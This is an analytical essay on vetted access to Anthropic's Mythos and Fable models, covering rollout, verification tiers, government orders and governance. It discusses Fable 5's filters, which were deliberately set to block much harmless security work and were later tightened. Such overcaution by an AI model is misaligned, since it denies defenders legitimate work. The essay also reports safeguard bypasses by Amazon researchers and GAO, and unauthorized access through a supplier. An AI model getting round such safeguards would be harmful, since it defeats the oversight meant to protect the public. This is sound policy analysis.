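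Casper's prediction about the source of the model is plausible, since attackers have good reason to avoid a service that refuses them and keeps records. But it is hard to prove wrong, because after an attack that used a closed model, almost anyone would call its safeguards poor for having failed. GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of four leading chatbots in early 2026, and it is unclear whether those chatbots should count as poorly protected. The prediction can be tested fairly only if somebody has rated the model's safeguards before the attack, as Tech Against Terrorism has started to do for more than 130 models.

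## Whether access can be granted by identity

Vetted access works only if somebody can tell defenders from attackers and if the people turned away accept that judgement. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models are a good test of this, because each Fable model differs from its matching Mythos model only in its safeguards and in who is allowed to use it.

### Who got Mythos, and in what order

Anthropic began by giving access to makers of software that everyone else depends on. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners that got Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. A repair to Linux or a web browser protects people who never use Mythos, so a short list of partners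 could help many others.

The model soon found flaws that people had missed for decades. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Mozilla used the preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that by June the bottleneck was checking, reporting and repairing the flaws the partners had found.

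The first group given access included few organisations from power, water, healthcare or communications. Around the end of April, Anthropic proposed admitting about 70 more companies. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, already had access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On June 2, after weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, including some from the underrepresented industries.

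European institutions waited longer. In late April Germany's central bank urged the EU to demand access to Mythos, arguing that banks could not otherwise test their systems against an attacker who had it, The Next Web reported. In May Anthropic did not attend a European Parliament hearing because of the short notice. Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* quotes a Dutch member, Kim van Sparrentak, who found this "extremely worrying". By June 1 Anthropic had decided to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

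Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners on June 9. Three days later, after Amazon researchers had reported a way past some of Fable's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover.

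Anthropic later found that much weaker models could do everything described in the Amazon report, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that a coalition of leading security experts made the same argument. If they were right, the order kept little from attackers. The government may have known more than it disclosed, but its letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

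American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos. On June 26 the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). About 100 American organisations got it back, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Some early testers, including the security company Dragos, had kept the older preview after the US order, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was cut off, as Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30. ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September, and Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that it still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

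In October Anthropic opened applications for Mythos to security teams and individuals in general. A separate programme for biologists was still invitation-only in September (IntuitionLabs, 2026), but life scientists could also apply by November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

### What an applicant has to show

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access. All of them include Mythos, and the safeguards on hacking loosen at each level.

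| Level | Work it allows | Who may apply | Most users allowed | What the applicant must show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Studying malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, and building tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Also background checks on staff and evidence of real testing work | Two weeks |
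| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | Also authority to test such systems; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government | None |

An individual supplies a government photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie to help show that they are the person on the ID. These checks establish the applicant's identity but not their intentions.

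Evidence from institutions is a better guide to whether an applicant can be trusted. A testing company can qualify by belonging to FIRST, an international association of security teams that requires existing members to vouch for new ones. An applicant's stated purpose is weak evidence at first, since anyone can write a good description, but it becomes more useful once the developer can compare it with what the customer does. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Some customers with an existing exemption can avoid this for now, so Anthropic has less data to examine if one of them misuses the model.

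Approval for security work leaves the biology filters in place, so a dishonest security company would get no extra help with pathogens. This limits the damage from a mistaken approval.

OpenAI started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, two months before Glasswing. The programme has three levels of verification, according to Machine Herald (2026). On April 30, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026). In April 2025, Google had offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, free to selected organisations, professionals and nonprofits for research.

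For biology, OpenAI requires a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. By that standard, a vaccine laboratory could ask about viruses more credibly than a shipping company could. OpenAI's earlier *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was for select institutions that already had service agreements, and OpenAI also considered their biosafety and security controls. Requiring an affiliation makes more sense in biology than in hacking, because someone with no laboratory has less legitimate use for advanced help with viruses, whereas one person with a laptop can find and report a serious software flaw.

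### How approved access reaches the wrong people

In Project Glasswing's first known failure, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview without permission on the day the project began. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. About two weeks later they still had access, though they had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. Tech Brew (2026) notes that they got access before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

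Better checks on the partners would not have prevented this, because the weak point was a supplier. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have gained access. The incident makes that easier to believe but is not evidence that it happened.

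False identities can pass quite thorough checks. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains people to recognise online deception, hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer. The operative had used a stolen American identity to get through four video interviews and a background check. KnowBe4 caught the operative only when its monitoring detected malware loading on the new employee's computer.

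Insiders can apply for access under their real names. In December 2025 two American cybersecurity professionals pleaded guilty to ransomware attacks. One had managed companies' responses to break-ins, and the other had negotiated with extortionists on behalf of victims. Either could have been a convincing applicant for Defense Access. The army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters could also have been a convincing applicant to a biology programme.

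Thieves and resellers can also put an honest customer's account in the wrong hands, and an account with fewer safeguards is worth more to them. Anthropic limits the number of users at the upper levels and requires frequent changes of access keys. From December 15, even Defense Access requires phishing-resistant login. But organisations attest to many of these controls themselves, so Anthropic partly depends on their honesty and competence.

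The hardest case is an honest organisation that gets hacked after it is approved. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malware in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it because they trusted the company. A check on SolarWinds' identity would have found nothing wrong. Only continued monitoring could catch such a case, and monitoring the use of hacking tools is difficult because an authorised test attack on a bank looks much like a real one. The AI developer may need to confirm that the bank agreed to the test.

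### How many honest people a check turns away

Even a very accurate check makes many mistakes when attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that one million people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. The check catches 99% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest.

Attackers admitted: 100 × 0.01 = 1

Honest applicants rejected: 999,900 × 0.02 ≈ 20,000

The check rejects 99 attackers along with those 20,000 honest people, so a rejected applicant has only about a 1 in 200 chance of being malicious. Treating rejection as evidence of bad intent would be unfair, and a developer that investigated every rejection would spend nearly all its time on honest people.

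Other policies make different trades:

| Policy | Attackers admitted | Honest people turned away |
|---|---|---|
| The check described above | 1 | About 20,000 |
| A gentler check that catches 90% and wrongly rejects 0.2% | 10 | About 2,000 |
| The original check, with a second review of everyone it rejects | About 2 | About 400 |
| The original check, with up to ten attempts for each person | About 10 | Almost none |

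The second review admits about 19,600 more honest people and only one more attacker, but these figures assume that it is as accurate as the first check and that its mistakes are independent of the first check's. A good forgery might fool both, and an honest volunteer without certificates might fail both. A review therefore helps most if it uses different evidence, such as a call to a known colleague. Anthropic allows rejected applicants to try again after seven days, which helps honest people but also gives attackers more chances unless reviewers take earlier attempts into account.

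Strict vetting can't replace limits on the number of users for the most dangerous capabilities, because criminals can take over accounts after they are approved. The original check approves about 980,000 honest people. If criminals took over one in 10,000 of their accounts each year, they would gain 98 accounts, compared with the one attacker who got through the check. Wingrove and Metz report that about 200 firms had Mythos through Glasswing in early June. If each filled the 25 places that Specialized Access now allows, there would be 5,000 users, and at the same rate criminals would take over one account every two years.

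The acceptable balance between admitting attackers and rejecting defenders depends on the capability. Giving one more attacker a hacking model adds little to the threat from the many who can use open-weight models, which have recently been only months behind the leading models, while rejecting 20,000 defenders might leave many systems unrepaired. A developer should therefore lean towards admitting people who want help with defensive security work. It should lean towards rejecting people who want detailed help with making pathogens, because a single attacker could do enormous harm and most biologists don't need that help.

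Nobody knows how many honest people identity checks reject or how many attackers they approve, because developers can count only the honest people who complain and the attackers they notice. Many attackers may never apply, since a criminal with a good enough open model has little reason to prove their identity to a company like Anthropic. If so, attackers would make up a smaller share of applicants, and the checks would prevent fewer attacks than their rejections suggest.

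### The people left outside

Defenders without approval have to use the public version, whose filters often block ordinary security work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to stop many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. After the Amazon report, it added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more routine coding by programmers who had done nothing wrong.

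Vetting can reduce this problem, but it favours people with an established employer. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, and only with a paid plan. A small testing firm without an established accreditation must have been in business for a year and have two certified testers to get Red Team Access. Independent researchers who work under pseudonyms, sometimes because companies have threatened to sue them, have to give Anthropic their real names. The process can be quick, though. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked one morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, but one case doesn't show how often other applications fail.

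In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient. They want similar help for schools, hospitals and small government agencies, few of which have a team that could use Mythos even if they were allowed to.

Supporters of restricted access can point out that people without access still benefit when the makers of shared software, such as Linux or Firefox, repair a flaw. But those repairs don't help a hospital whose flaw is in its own outdated records system, or a bank that wants to test how its computers fit together.

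A better answer is to give people the model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, have been able to use Mythos 5 to search their own code and suggest repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access because the customer can't instruct the model to build an attack. The customer gets much of the defensive benefit without becoming another holder of the capability to attack. Anthropic was also working with makers of other security products to offer Mythos in the same way. This approach is harder to apply to biology, where the answer to a question may itself be dangerous.

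More access to Mythos might not have helped everyone. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations expected defenders to be overwhelmed because attackers could use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them. Thousands of extra users finding flaws would also add to the work of the few volunteers who maintain open-source software. That is a good reason to pay the volunteers, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, but it is a weaker reason to exclude a company that has its own staff to fix the flaws it finds.

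Anthropic describes the narrow access as temporary and expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools. It expanded access from about 50 partners to open applications in six months. But defenders who gained access only in October had a short head start, because an open-weight model matched Mythos 5 in December.

### Who should decide

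In April Anthropic chose who would get access to Mythos. Its partners included Amazon and Google, which had invested in it, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners it named. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic used Mythos to reward investors or customers, but a rival bank had no way to check this or appeal the decision. Anthropic still reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion".

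A company at least knows its own model and can act quickly. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that reviewers consider whether someone could divert the model or force an approved organisation to give up its access. They are also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, spies or police. These precautions are sensible, since a government may be able to order an honest water company to hand over its tools. But if the water company is refused access for that reason, it loses protection because of a government it can't control. The NSA's early access also suggests that Anthropic will make exceptions for its own country's spies.

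A government may know which firms are fronts for foreign intelligence, which a developer usually can't find out. Courts and voters can also hold a government to account. In June, however, the US government used nationality as its test, which is a poor guide to intent. The two cybersecurity professionals who turned to ransomware were American, and the North Korean at KnowBe4 had American papers. Nationality is a better guide to which government could pressure someone, so it has some use at the highest level of access. Checking the nationality of every user of a public model would be expensive and intrusive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told AI companies to consider whether they now needed ways to determine their users' nationality.

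In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) criticise the American process because its standards are unknown and its legal authority is disputed. They suspect that passing it depended as much on good relations with officials as on safety. Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad, since the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military use. They also warn that developers who expect a ban may stop telling the government about dangerous capabilities. They would begin with voluntary reviews by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and build up its staff, so that officials have options other than a ban. They expect that without this civilian expertise, decisions will pass to the military and intelligence agencies, which favour secrecy.

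Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a fair and transparent process set by law. Anthropic has also promised American officials early access to its most capable models. This would better inform American decisions, but it gives other countries no say in them.

Smaller countries object that they depend on decisions the US government makes for its own reasons. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Competition between companies helped Europeans a little. In May, while Anthropic was still holding back, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model, IAPP reported. But in June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners that the US government had approved, so having two American suppliers did not give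 Europeans two independent sources. Europeans also depend on others for open-weight models, which come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories, according to CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank. CEPS adds that Europe has very little influence over the models or the platforms that distribute them.

Sharing access through one regional agency doesn't fully solve this. The Next Web expected EU countries to want their own cybersecurity agencies to see what Mythos had found, and banks to push for direct access instead of relying on ENISA. They would have good reason, since ENISA can't test every bank in Europe, but each added agency or bank would be another place where access could leak. Washington can reasonably ask who would be responsible for a leak.

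An international body could treat countries more evenly. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually take over large security projects such as Glasswing, but it has not proposed how countries would be represented. Security teams from many countries can agree on whom to admit, as they do in FIRST, but national law can override them. FIRST is legally based in the United States, and in 2019 it suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export controls.

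If an international body that approved access included every major power, Russia and China could ask it to approve their own security agencies. The United States would be unlikely to let such a body order an American company to share its most dangerous model. The body could more realistically publish common standards, recognise identity checks from different countries and hear appeals from rejected defenders, while developers and governments kept a veto over the highest level of access. A Kenyan hospital or a Brazilian researcher could then learn why they were rejected and what evidence would change the decision.
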